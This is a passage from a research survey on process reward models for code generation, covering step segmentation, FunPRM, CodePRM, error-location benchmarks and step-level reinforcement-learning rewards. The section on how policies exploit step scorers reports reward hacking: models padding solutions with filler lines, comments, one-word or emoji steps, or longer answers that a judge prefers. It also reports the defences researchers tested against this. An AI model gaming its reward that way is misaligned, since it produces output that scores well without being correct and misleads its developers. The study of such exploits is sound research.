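Measuring an agreement rate near 80% to within three percentage points would take about 700 steps, or somewhat more because steps from the same solution are related. Those 700 steps would require about 90,000 rollouts. Human labeling on this scale also seems feasible. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), 21 people assessed the reasoning of programming models. For Fan and colleagues' code-reasoning benchmark, two people judged whether whole chains of reasoning were sound and whether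 the code followed them, with a kappa of 0.769. The new experiment would need labels for single steps, on which people may agree less, and it would have to keep the programs that depart from their reasoning, which Fan and colleagues discarded.

If success rates measure correctness with some noise, they should separate sound steps from wrong ones more clearly as the tests improve, and the choice of completer should matter little. If many wrong steps still lead to passing programs as often as sound ones do under the stronger tests, success rates measure something other than correctness. The record of retractions would show how many of those wrong steps the completers had repaired and how many had never affected the program.

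## Whether methods from mathematics carry over to code

Most of the evidence on step labels comes from mathematics. A step in a mathematical solution often contains a partial result, such as the wrong sum in the Hungarian exam question, which a reader can check by redoing the calculation. A thought about a program is usually more abstract. Li and colleagues note in the CodePRM paper that it may be a choice of algorithm, data structure or order of work, which makes it hard to trace faulty code back to the thought behind it. Many different programs can also implement the same thought, so one program's failure is only weak evidence against the thought.

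Mistakes in mathematics and programming also differ. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors that people had marked in long solutions by several reasoning models. Faulty reasoning was the most common kind in both mathematics (25.3%) and programming (21.5%). Calculation mistakes made up another 15.4% in mathematics, while formal errors made up 16.7% in programming and coding mistakes 11.8%. Most of the models they tested recognized calculation mistakes best and mistakes of strategy worst. Choosing a plain window for a list with negative numbers is a mistake of strategy, so a scorer trained mainly on arithmetic and algebra could easily miss it.

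### Where one step ends and the next begins

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step in programming. Here is the window program written as two functions, each with a short description (a docstring) at the top:

```python
def longest_block(nums, k):
    """Keep a window whose sum is at most k."""
    left = total = best = 0
    for right in range(len(nums)):
        total += nums[right]
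        left, total = shrink(nums, left, total, k)
        best = max(best, right - left + 1)
    return best

def shrink(nums, left, total, k):
    """Drop numbers from the left until the sum fits."""
    while total > k:
        total -= nums[left]
        left += 1
    return left, total
```

| Unit | Steps in this solution | Where the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| Token | More than 100 | Scattered over several tokens |
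| Line | 14 | The `while` line and the two below it |
| Function | 2 | `shrink`, or the choice of a window in `longest_block` |
| Thought | 4, before any code | The claim that the sum can only rise |
| Point of low confidence | Depends on the model | Perhaps after "window" or `while` |

Smaller units require more rollouts to label. At eight rollouts per step, this program needs 112 if it is divided by line and 16 if it is divided by function. Many small units also can't be judged on their own. For example, `left += 1` is right or wrong only in relation to the loop around it. Yu and colleagues likewise found that scoring single lines of reasoning worked badly. However, the program never states the false claim about sums, so only a method that also divides the reasoning can give that claim its own label.

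*AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty to decide where steps end. The method samples 30 solutions per problem and records the probability the model gave each token. It then sets a threshold that about 2% of tokens fall below, and ends a step at each of those tokens. The 2% figure comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which the paper cites for the share of human thinking that is deep, so there is little reason to expect it to suit programs. Each step gets a hard label from eight rollouts. Solutions to LeetCode problems averaged 5.69 steps under this method and 14.4 lines, so labeling by step needs about 60% fewer rollouts than labeling by line.

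In these solutions, 80% of the low-confidence tokens, which mark the ends of steps, were in comments, mostly ones that planned the lines to come. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model is less certain when it plans than when it writes code. As support, they state that comments make up only 19% of all tokens, but their table gives 74% of tokens and 20% of lines. A token in a comment is about 1.4 times as likely as a token of code to mark the end of a step by the table's figures, and about 17 times as likely by the figure in the text.

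A model can also assign high probability to a false claim. If it has learned from many correct window solutions for positive numbers, it may write the false claim about sums without any drop in probability. The method would then not cut there, and the claim would get the same label as the text around it.

### Functions as steps

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, treat each function as a step. They prompt the model to put separate operations into separate functions, with the main function first and a docstring in each. A 7-billion-parameter scorer reads the program up to the end of each function and outputs a plus or a minus. Each function's score is the probability of a plus divided by the combined probability of the two signs, and the program's score is the average across its functions.

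The training labels start as soft labels from rollouts. Because these are noisy, FunPRM corrects them using the test results of finished programs. Every unfinished program in the training set has its own adjustable correction, which the method adds to its label, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Training then alternates between two operations:

$$\hat\phi = \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi L\big(f_\phi(S_n),\, g_\theta(\hat R)\big), \qquad\qquad \min_\theta\; L\big(f_{\hat\phi}(S_m),\, R\big).$$

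On the left, the scorer f, with parameters φ, takes one training step of size η on the unfinished programs S_n, using the rollout labels R̂ corrected by g_θ as targets. On the right, the method measures the updated scorer's error L in predicting the test results R of the finished programs S_m, and changes the corrections to reduce that error.

Suppose three of eight rollouts from the function `longest_block` happen to pass, giving it a label of 0.375. Training on this label makes the scorer rate similar window programs higher. If finished window programs fail their tests, this change makes the scorer's predictions for them less accurate, so the method lowers the label.

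Zhang and colleagues describe the test results as clean, unlike final answers in mathematics, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. But the correction only makes the labels better predictors of those results, so it cannot reveal mistakes the tests miss.

For each test problem, a language model wrote eight programs and the scorer picked one without running any of them. The table gives pass@1 in percent on 454 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 340 practical tasks from BigCodeBench that use software libraries. The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on the same problems, but only on finished programs.

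| Model that wrote the programs | LiveCodeBench: one program / ORM / FunPRM | BigCodeBench: one program / ORM / FunPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.1 / 35.4 / 36.3 | 46.3 / 46.8 / 47.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 / 28.4 / 29.7 | 41.8 / 40.6 / 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0 / 18.7 / 21.4 | 40.9 / 40.6 / 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 16.9 / 18.0 / 19.6 | 36.3 / 39.0 / 39.7 |

FunPRM beat the outcome reward model in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. The function prompt may also have changed the quality of the candidate programs, so the lead may not come entirely from scoring steps.

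A smaller experiment removed one part of the method at a time. With OpenAI's o4-mini writing the programs, the full method solved 106 of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems. It solved 105 without the function prompt, when it scores only whole programs, and 105 without the label correction. The experiment is too small to show that either part helps.

Some hard problems have single-function solutions. Such a solution has only one step, so FunPRM can estimate how likely it is to pass but cannot locate a fault within it.

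### How CodePRM scores thoughts

CodePRM uses thoughts in ordinary language as its steps. Li and colleagues collected training data from 600 problems in the APPS collection with a tree search. The search starts from the problem, proposes several possible first thoughts, adds further thoughts to each, and at various points has the model write a program that follows the thoughts so far. It runs each program on tests. A thought's label is the average share of tests passed by all the programs that descend from it:

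$$p(s) = \frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{c \in C_s} p(c),$$

where C_s is the set of programs written after prefix s and p(c) is the share of tests that program c passes. In one of their examples, six programs pass 96%, 86%, 100%, 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests. A thought that all six share gets 0.57, while a later thought that led only to the last three gets 0.21.

Li and colleagues defend this soft label against the hard label used in mathematics. If every program from a thought passes more than 90% of its tests but none passes all of them, the hard label would be 0, even though the thought led to nearly correct code. But the soft label has the same disadvantage as rewarding the share of tests passed. If the window programs fail only one test in ten, the false claim about sums gets a label of 0.9.

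The more important change is to the scorer's input. Process reward models for mathematics usually take the problem and the steps. CodePRM, which has 7 billion parameters, also takes a finished program that follows the steps and a report of which tests the program failed and how. The researchers divided each problem's tests in half so that the report wouldn't directly reveal the label. The report covers the public half, and the private half supplies the labels and the final evaluation.

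The scorer was tested on 300 other APPS problems, 100 at each of three difficulty levels. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 chains of four thoughts and a program for each chain, and a scorer chose one of the 16 programs. The table shows how many problems the chosen programs solved.

| Scorer | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MATH-SHEPHERD*, 7B | 37 | 37 | 21 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 38 | 37 | 21 |
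| Skywork, 7B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| CodePRM, 7B | 54 | 52 | 23 |

Li and colleagues also trained a scorer the way scorers are usually trained for mathematics, with hard labels and without the program or test report as input. It chose programs no better than random selection. They conclude that a scorer cannot judge thoughts about code in isolation. The missing inputs, rather than the labels, are probably the main cause, since a version of CodePRM with hard labels solved about as many problems as the version with average pass rates.

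CodePRM can also guide repairs. If a program fails a public test, the scorer rates the thoughts behind it, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites those with low scores. Combined with a tree search, this solved 62, 57 and 29 problems at the three levels, compared with 59, 49 and 28 for RethinkMCTS, an earlier search that always rewrites the most recent thought.

### Ranking programs or locating bad thoughts

Unlike the methods it is compared with, CodePRM is given test reports, so it could outperform them without judging the thoughts at all. Half of a problem's tests are public, and a program that passes all of those will usually do well on the private half. A scorer that learned only to prefer programs with good test reports would therefore usually choose good programs, but it could not identify which thought caused a failure.

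Li and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Adding the program and test report also made untrained models better at choosing among programs. One baseline, PG-TD, searches for a program token by token, with the share of tests passed as its only reward, and it solved 118 of the 300 problems. CodePRM solved 129 when choosing among 16 programs, and the best rival scorer solved 96. The comparison is rough because PG-TD searches differently, but it suggests that test results alone could account for much of CodePRM's lead.

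The repair experiments come closer to testing whether a scorer can locate an error. In one version, the model rewrites only the lowest-scoring thought. The resulting programs passed 76.4%, 76.3% and 42.5% of the private tests at the three levels with CodePRM as the scorer, and 74.1%, 76.4% and 43.5% with GPT-4o-mini, which had no special training. CodePRM was therefore no better overall at picking the one thought to rewrite. When the model instead rewrote every thought that scored below a threshold, CodePRM did much better on competition problems, at 48.2% compared with 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. That result also depends on how many thoughts each scorer flags, and Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting too many can turn correct thoughts into wrong ones.

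Testing how well a scorer chooses among programs cannot show whether step-level scoring carries over from mathematics to code. The invented scores below illustrate this by comparing a scorer that judges only the finished program with one that can locate the faulty reasoning step.

| Solution | Program-only scorer, thoughts 1 to 4 | Locating scorer, thoughts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Check every block (passes) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
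| Window (fails) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 |

A developer using either scorer would choose the passing solution, by average or lowest score, but only the locating scorer shows that the problem starts at the second thought and becomes serious at the third.

A test within single solutions would tell them apart. People would mark the first wrong thought in each of a set of failed solutions, and the scorer would have to find it. Knowing that the program failed would not help, because all the thoughts in a solution share the same program and test report. The scorer might still do well by learning that errors tend to occur late, so researchers should compare it with a rule that always picks the most common position.

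Another check would be to replace only the false claim in the third thought with a true one, keeping the program and report fixed. A scorer that can locate errors should then give that thought a higher score, while the score from one that judges only the program should barely change. The test should also include programs that pass despite a false thought, since a scorer that judges only the program would give every step in them a high score.

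Zhang and colleagues argue that CodePRM is not a process reward model in the standard sense, because it cannot score an unfinished program, which has no test report. A developer can have a model complete the program first, as Li and colleagues' search does, but the score then also depends on the quality of the completion.

### Scorers trained on mathematics

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict that of Li and colleagues. They trained two 72-billion-parameter scorers on 400,000 examples each. One learned from mathematics, using PRM800K and *MATH-SHEPHERD* data filtered by requiring several language models to agree on where the error was. The other learned from programming solutions that a language model had written and labeled. Neither scorer's input included test reports. The table gives the average pass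 rate over four programming benchmarks, in percent.

| Model that wrote the programs | No selection | Mathematics scorer | Code scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics scorer did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code scorer did better in two, and they tied in two. This may mean judging steps is a general skill. It could also mean the code labels were poor, since they came from a language model and the code scorer could learn only what that model detected.

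Chen and colleagues offer a third possibility, that both scorers may partly reward a careful style. This would help in both mathematics and programming but would not show where a mistake is. They compared the internal activity that different answers produce in a model, and found that the answers the two scorers preferred were more alike than answers in general. In one example, a scorer gave high marks to a solution that included a pause to rethink.

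In both studies, training a scorer on code made no clear difference. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the *MATH-SHEPHERD* scorer, trained only on mathematics, solved 95 of 300 problems, while Skywork's two scorers, which are meant for both mathematics and code, solved 96 and 90. The studies disagree about whether a scorer can choose programs well without seeing test results.

One likely reason is that the scorers read different things. Li and colleagues describe an ordinary process reward model as reading the problem and the thoughts but not the program. A scorer that reads only four short thoughts cannot detect a missing import. Chen and colleagues' solutions contained both reasoning and code, so their scorers could presumably detect such errors. Two studies used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter scorer, which allows a comparison. In the FunPRM experiments, where it read the code line by line,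 it improved LiveCodeBench results by 0.8 to 1.9 points over a single program for all five models. It made little difference on BigCodeBench, so reading the code helps only somewhat.

Scorer size may also matter, since Chen and colleagues' scorers were about ten times as large as Li and colleagues'. But smaller mathematics scorers can help too. Liu and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters to choose among 64 solutions to each of 175 LeetCode problems. It picked a correct program for 34.3% of the problems, while the model's single most likely answer was correct for 26.3%. A scorer trained on code reached 37.7%, but this six-problem gap between the scorers may not come from the training data, because they had different base models.

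The quality of the mathematical data could explain more. Chen and colleagues trained a better scorer for mathematics on their filtered set than on either of its two sources. Their scorers also came from the same family of models that wrote the programs they judged, which may have made the text easier to assess, whereas Li and colleagues' candidates came from GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers could separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the input by giving every scorer the same candidates in three forms: thoughts alone, thoughts with the program, and thoughts with the program and its test report. For each form, they would train a mathematics scorer and a code scorer from the same base model.

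### Benchmarks for finding the faulty step

Testing how well a method chooses among programs measures its ability to locate errors only indirectly, and most benchmarks that measure this ability directly use mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, names two exceptions: Big-Bench Mistake, which covers logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, which includes code among its seven subjects. Newer work often leaves out programming too. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests a method for finding the first error in a solution, using mathematics problems and 450 medical solutions, half of which contain a deliberately inserted error.

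The most detailed evidence for programming comes from DeltaBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues. It has 1,236 long solutions, 373 of them in programming. GPT-4 divided each solution into sections, 16 on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the ones that contained errors. A model's task is to find all the faulty sections. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if it finds most of them and flags few sound ones.

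| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 24.2 | 22.0 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted to find errors | 37.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to find errors | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to find errors | 24.2 | 29.3 |

The Qwen scorers, which were trained on mathematics, did worse on programming than on mathematics. The general models in the table did better on programming, so errors in code reasoning are not inherently harder to find. The contrast suggests that the ability to locate errors transfers only partly from mathematics to code. The larger Qwen scorer was no better than the smaller one, so greater size does not guarantee transfer. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may score much higher.

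Skywork's very low results partly reflect the scoring rule. He et al. counted a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset, which penalizes a scorer whose scores vary more between problems than within them. They also checked how often the lowest-scoring section of each solution was faulty. Across all subjects, it was faulty 31.6% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer and 49.2% for the smaller Qwen scorer.

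Two other tests cover parts of the task. Fan and colleagues' LCB-RB benchmark pairs a better and a worse chain of reasoning for the same programming problem. A scorer must pick the better one but need not find the mistake in the other. *StepCodeReasoner* tested whether models could judge statements about the values of variables while a program runs. GPT-4o was right 72.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 64.8%. An interpreter can check such statements with certainty, but not whether a plan suits the problem.

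Whether test reports help CodePRM locate faulty reasoning has not yet been tested, and DeltaBench's programming solutions could be used to find out. People have already marked the faulty sections, so a researcher would only have to extract the final programs, run them on public tests and add the reports to CodePRM's input. If CodePRM located the faulty sections no better with the reports than without them, its advantage would be in ranking programs.

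## Whether step-level credit trains better code models

CodePRM and FunPRM choose among programs that a model has already written, without changing the model. A developer can also use step scores as rewards to train the model, but a scorer that is good at choosing programs may work badly as a reward. To choose among 16 programs, it only has to rank those 16. During training, the model keeps moving toward whatever scores highest, including kinds of text that were absent from the scorer's training data.

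In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added step scores from a process reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels, accuracy fell to 11.2% and then declined further. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge process reward models by their effect on the policy being trained.

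### The ByteDance experiment

Dai and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested step credit in training for programming. Their paper dates from 2024, and Dai and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference in 2025. The experiment had five stages:

1. They trained two models with PPO on about 30,000 programming problems, with a pass-or-fail reward. One was Qwen2.5-7B and the other was Doubao-Lite, an in-house model of similar size.
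2. They saved the policy at four points during this run and had each saved version write several programs per problem.
3. They labeled each program's lines by binary search, as OmegaPRM does, with 20 completions per prefix. Lines before the first apparent error got a label of +1, and the rest got -1.
4. They trained a scorer to predict these labels, starting from the critic of the first run.
5. They repeated the PPO training with the scorer's help.

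The scorer can help in two ways. As a *dense reward*, it adds a weighted score at the end of every line. The weight is 0.25 if the program fails and only 0.025 if it passes, because a passing program needs little more guidance. In *value initialization*, PPO's critic starts as a copy of the scorer and keeps learning during training. The table gives pass@1 in percent for all four combinations of these options. The LiveCodeBench version used had 612 problems.

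| Model | Dense reward | Value initialization | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | No | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Yes | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | No | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | Yes | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | No | No | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | No | Yes | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | Yes | No | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
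| Doubao-Lite | Yes | Yes | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using the scorer both ways gave each model its best LiveCodeBench result, with gains of 2.6 points for Qwen (about 16 problems) and 1.6 points for Doubao-Lite (about 10 problems). Value initialization alone accounts for 2.1 of Qwen's 2.6 points but gave Doubao-Lite no gain on this benchmark. Dai and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

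With the scorer used both ways, both models still solved fewer than 2% of LiveCodeBench's hard problems. Step credit should matter most on these problems, because a policy seldom passes them and so learns little from final results. Qwen gained mostly on easy problems (from 60.9% to 66.3%) and Doubao-Lite on medium ones (from 7.2% to 12.0%).

Value initialization also gives the critic an advantage unrelated to the step labels, because the scorer began as the critic of a finished training run. A fairer comparison would include a run that reuses the old critic without the labels, but none of the four combinations does this.

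### Choosing the scorer's training data

The benefit depended heavily on which programs the scorer learned from. The next table gives Doubao-Lite's LiveCodeBench score for each choice.

| Programs used to train the scorer | Number | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | | 28.2 |
| All | 838,000 | 26.9 |
| All except those for problems where every program failed beyond repair | 630,000 | 27.8 |
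| Only those for problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 26.9 |
| Only failed programs with an opening that could still pass | 352,000 | 29.8 |

The policy did worse with three of the four scorers than with no scorer. Every program in the last set changes from good lines to bad ones at some point, so the scorer has to learn where. In the full set, many programs have the same label on every line, and a scorer can predict those labels by recognizing the problem. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that such data teaches little beyond memorization. They compared the four sets on the benchmark they used for the main results, which probably inflates the winning score slightly.

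In one of their examples, the scorer seems more accurate than its labels. Binary search placed the first error at the header of a new function and labeled both that line and the next, `password = "a"`, as -1. The scorer gave these two harmless lines 0.87 and 0.93, and its scores turned negative only on the line after them.

### Longer responses

A single test result covers more steps in a long solution, so step credit should help more there. Dai and colleagues compared policies trained with and without the scorer on responses of different lengths. The scorer consistently helped on responses longer than 100 tokens, but made no difference or did slight harm on shorter ones. They suggest that the policy has already explored short problems well, so the scorer acts like a biased estimate of the final result on those problems.

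These responses are short by current standards. The programs that trained the best scorer averaged about 17 lines and 216 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they start the program. The comparison also groups each policy's responses by their length. If one policy writes longer programs for easy problems, those problems move into a different group, which could change the pattern even if the step-level credit is no better.

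### How a policy exploits a step scorer

If a program's reward includes the sum of its line scores, every extra line with a positive score increases the reward. Suppose the window program has 14 lines, and the scorer gives +1 to the first ten and -1 to the last four. The scores add up to 6, so at a weight of 0.25 the failing program receives 1.5. A correct program of the same length receives 1 for passing and 14 × 0.025 = 0.35 for its lines, a total of 1.35. The failing program therefore receives the higher reward, and each useless line added before the error would increase it by another 0.25.

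Dai and colleagues stop this by dividing each line's score by the number of lines, T:

$$R_{\mathrm{line}}(m) = \frac{1}{T}\,R_\phi(x, y^{\le m}),$$

where R_φ is the scorer's output for problem x and the program's first m lines. The line rewards now add up to an average between -1 and 1. A failing program can earn at most 0.25 and a passing one earns at least 0.975.

The policy could still raise the average by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. In the example, the average is 6/14 = 0.43. Fourteen comments scored +1 would raise it to 20/28 = 0.71. Dai and colleagues therefore gave comments a neutral label of 0, so the same fourteen comments would lower the average to 6/28 = 0.21.

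The second repair is incomplete. A program with four good lines and ten bad ones averages -0.43, and adding 14 neutral comments raises that to -0.21. Harmless filler code, such as an unused variable, can still receive a positive score. Because comments are neutral, the false claim about sums would score 0 if the model wrote it in a comment. The experiment therefore tests credit for lines of code and provides little evidence about credit for the reasoning behind them.

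Policies trained on mathematics have learned similar tricks. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the policy began adding steps that contained only a single word or an emoji. The scorer gave each of these steps 0.1 to 0.2, but one solution received a total reward of 146. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of the reward on the share of correct steps, and the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. When they instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps and added up the results, the policy put the whole solution into one step. Dividing by the number of steps can therefore create a new incentive, depending on the rest of the reward.

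A policy can also exploit scores for a whole chain of reasoning. In *PAPO* (2026), a policy reached 44.0% accuracy in the first 300 training steps and then began to write much longer answers, which the judge preferred. Its accuracy eventually fell to 2.4%, while its reward reached the maximum of 1.

Gao and colleagues tried two other repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, so extra steps can never earn a positive reward. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so most scores cancel when added up. Together, they raised accuracy to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% when only final answers were rewarded, so step scores that had been very harmful became slightly useful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another method, PURE, which gives most of the weight to the lowest-scoring step, and padding cannot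 raise the lowest score.

### Potential-based rewards

A result from 1999 by Ng and colleagues shows how to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Let Φ(s) be any score for a prefix s, called its potential. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, the developer adds the following reward whenever a step takes the policy from prefix s to prefix s':

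$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and every finished solution must have a potential of zero. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate potentials cancel, and the added rewards for a whole solution come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

This total depends only on the problem, so no amount of padding can raise it.

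This example uses invented potentials of 0.25, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02 after the first four steps of the window solution. The potential is 0.25 for the problem alone and 0 for the finished program. The next table compares rewarding each score directly with rewarding the change in score.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Sum of potential-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | -0.25 |
| Ten empty remarks added after step 1, each leaving the score at 0.25 | 2.89 | -0.25 |
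| One remark added after step 1 that misleads the scorer into giving 0.90 | 1.29 | -0.25 |

The policy gains 0.65 for writing the misleading remark but loses 0.80 on the next step, when the score falls back to 0.10. Dai and colleagues' line reward lacks this protection because it uses the score itself as the reward. Gao and colleagues' Delta cancels most scores but leaves the first step's score in the total, so the policy can still gain a limited amount by making its first step look good.

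A potential-based reward has much the same effect as a critic. The rewards it adds from prefix s_t onward sum to -Φ(s_t), so the total remaining reward is R - Φ(s_t), where R is the test result. PPO at λ = 1 would compute the same quantity with a critic that predicts Φ. This helps explain why value initialization is safer than the dense reward, ByteDance's other use of the scores. Wrong scores in the critic make training noisier, or biased at lower λ, but the critic keeps learning from new results, whereas wrong scores in the dense reward remain part of what the policy is trained to maximize.

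The guarantee concerns which policy is best and does not ensure that training will find that policy sooner. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the speed-up depends on the learner's initial value estimates. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends keeping the potential fixed during training, although according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2012 extension covers potentials that vary with time. In ordinary GRPO, adding the summed shaping rewards to each solution's final reward would have no effect, because every solution to a problem would get the same -Φ(s_0) and subtracting the group average would remove it.

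Rewarding steps for changes in success rate can also leave the model little to learn from. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) notes that success rates stay the same across many consecutive steps, so most of these rewards are zero. Its method looks several steps ahead and gives earlier steps part of the reward for a later change.

Potential-based rewards don't change which policies are best, and this guarantee is also a drawback for oversight. If a false remark never lowers the pass rate, a policy that writes it is as good as one that doesn't, and a potential-based reward keeps them equal. A developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to use a reward that changes which policy is best, and accept some risk that the model will exploit it.

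### Does the position of the credit matter?

Step-level methods usually use extra information from a scorer or a stronger model. To test whether crediting individual steps helps, an experiment has to provide the same information to a control that gives every step in a solution the same credit.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. A stronger teacher model first solves the problem. If its solution is correct, the teacher then looks for the first mistake in each of the policy's failed solutions. Tokens from the mistake onward get the usual negative GRPO advantage, and earlier tokens get zero. The method then subtracts the average advantage over all tokens in the group, so that the advantages average zero.

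Suppose all eight solutions to the block problem are equally long, and the teacher places the mistake at the third of five steps in the four window solutions and at the last step in the two with a missing import. The average to subtract is then 0.23. The first two steps of a window solution get -0.23 instead of GRPO's -0.58, and its last three get -0.81. The sound reasoning before a missing import also gets -0.23, so the method reduces the undeserved penalty on correct steps but does not remove it.

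In the control, the same teacher judges whether each solution is correct, and every token in the solution gets the same advantage. The table gives average scores in percent on three sets of programming problems and four sets of mathematics problems.

| Policy | Teacher | Code: whole solution | Code: first mistake | Mathematics: whole solution | Mathematics: first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
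| Qwen3-4B | Frontier model | 24.8 | 26.0 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | 25.5 | 26.0 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-27B | 24.8 | 25.6 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | Frontier model | 24.9 | 24.9 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-32B | 22.7 | 23.6 | 50.2 | 51.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | Gemma3-27B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

Locating the mistake added an average of 2.1 points in mathematics but only about 0.8 in programming. Han and colleagues conclude that the gains come from where credit is placed, not just from having a teacher. This is less clear for code. Phi-4-mini scored 21.7% after ordinary GRPO, and its whole gain with the frontier teacher came from the verdict on complete solutions. Han and colleagues checked how well the teachers locate mistakes only in mathematics, where a teacher with a correct reference solution was off by an average of one to four sentences.

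Giving a positive advantage to the steps before a mistake made results worse. In mathematics, the strongest version of this bonus lengthened the average response from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. The bonus rewarded the policy for prolonging the safe part of a solution before attempting the difficult part.

Gan and colleagues also compared giving each step separate credit with ways of combining the same scorer's step scores into one advantage for the whole response. Separate credit produced the highest share of fully successful bug-exposing tests. In Xie and colleagues' rubric experiment, placing the scores on steps also worked slightly better for programming.

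### Credit from the policy's own solutions

*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a teacher nor a separate scorer. When at least two solutions in a group pass, the method shows the policy one passing solution and then recalculates the policy's token probabilities for another solution. Tokens whose predictions change more get more weight in the GRPO update. The test result still determines whether the update is positive or negative.

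An 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.2% on LiveCodeBench after this training, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 40.7% for DAPO. The methods used the same number of solutions and training steps, and each step took only 13% longer with this training. But weighting tokens in groups with some passing solutions raised the score only to 41.4%, half of the gain over GRPO. The other half came from a small bonus for variety in groups where every solution failed.

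The models also trained on LiveCodeBench's own problems, with half of each problem's tests held back for evaluation. The main result therefore measures performance on familiar problems with unseen tests. On Codeforces problems, which the models had not trained on, the method gave a 5.2% relative improvement over DAPO. This makes it less likely that the method merely fits the training problems better.

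### Agents and null results

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares two training runs for a code-repair agent, both starting from the same saved model and using the same overall reward. The agent trained with additional scores for individual steps repaired 53.0% of cases correctly, compared with 48.0% for the other, and took fewer steps. The shared starting point makes this a cleaner comparison than most.

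Step rewards also work well when a computer can measure partial progress. *IR4RL* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces an image. It draws the unfinished program's output at several points and rewards each part of the code for bringing the drawing closer to the target. This worked better than training on final results alone, and most of the gain came from the step rewards. The method relies on drawn elements staying in place as the program grows. A half-written solution to the block problem has no similar output to compare with a target.

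Better behavior at each step does not always lead to more working programs. *RLVP* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on real software repositories, where it solved essentially no tasks, so outcome rewards gave it nothing to learn from. In two separate runs with process rewards, the agent performed four to ten times as many productive actions and test runs and made far fewer untested edits, but its success rate stayed at zero in both.

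Other researchers found no benefit at all:

- *Thyme* (2025) describes a model that writes code to work with images. A reward for the quality of its reasoning, from a 72-billion-parameter judge, lowered performance. The judge gave one score for the whole chain, so the result says little about credit for single steps.
- *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of process reward on models of three sizes, including model judges and rule-based checks of intermediate values. None worked. The tasks were linear algebra and logical inference, and a reward that seemed plausible for one did not suit the other.

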